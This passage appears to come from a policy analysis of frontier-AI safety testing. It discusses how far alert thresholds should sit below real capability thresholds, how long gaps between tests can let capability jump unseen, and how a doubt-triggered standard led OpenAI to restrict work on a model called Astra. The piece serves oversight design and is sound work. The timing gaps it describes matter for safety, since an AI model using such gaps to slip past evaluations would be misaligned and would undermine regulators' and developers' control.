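Google sets alert thresholds below its real ones to give warning before a model reaches them. The longer the time between tests, the lower the alert threshold should be. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. If the real threshold were a 20-hour task, a regulator testing every three months would need an alert at about 13 hours, and one testing every six months would need it at about 8.

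That calculation assumes steady growth, and a single new model can jump well ahead of the trend. It also leaves no time for a dispute over the results. Testing partly trained models would help, although the final stages of training can add a lot of capability. OpenAI normally tests a model before deployment and adds checkpoints during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. Astra already existed when OpenAI's staff raised the alarm about it, so anyone who had stolen the weights would have had its capabilities.

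The standard of proof affects when a halt begins as much as the threshold does. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability, 25 days before it concluded that Astra had it. If the rule had required a positive finding, the work could have continued under the old controls for most of August. A rule triggered by doubt will halt some harmless models, so it needs a quick way to lift the halt when better tests come back negative.
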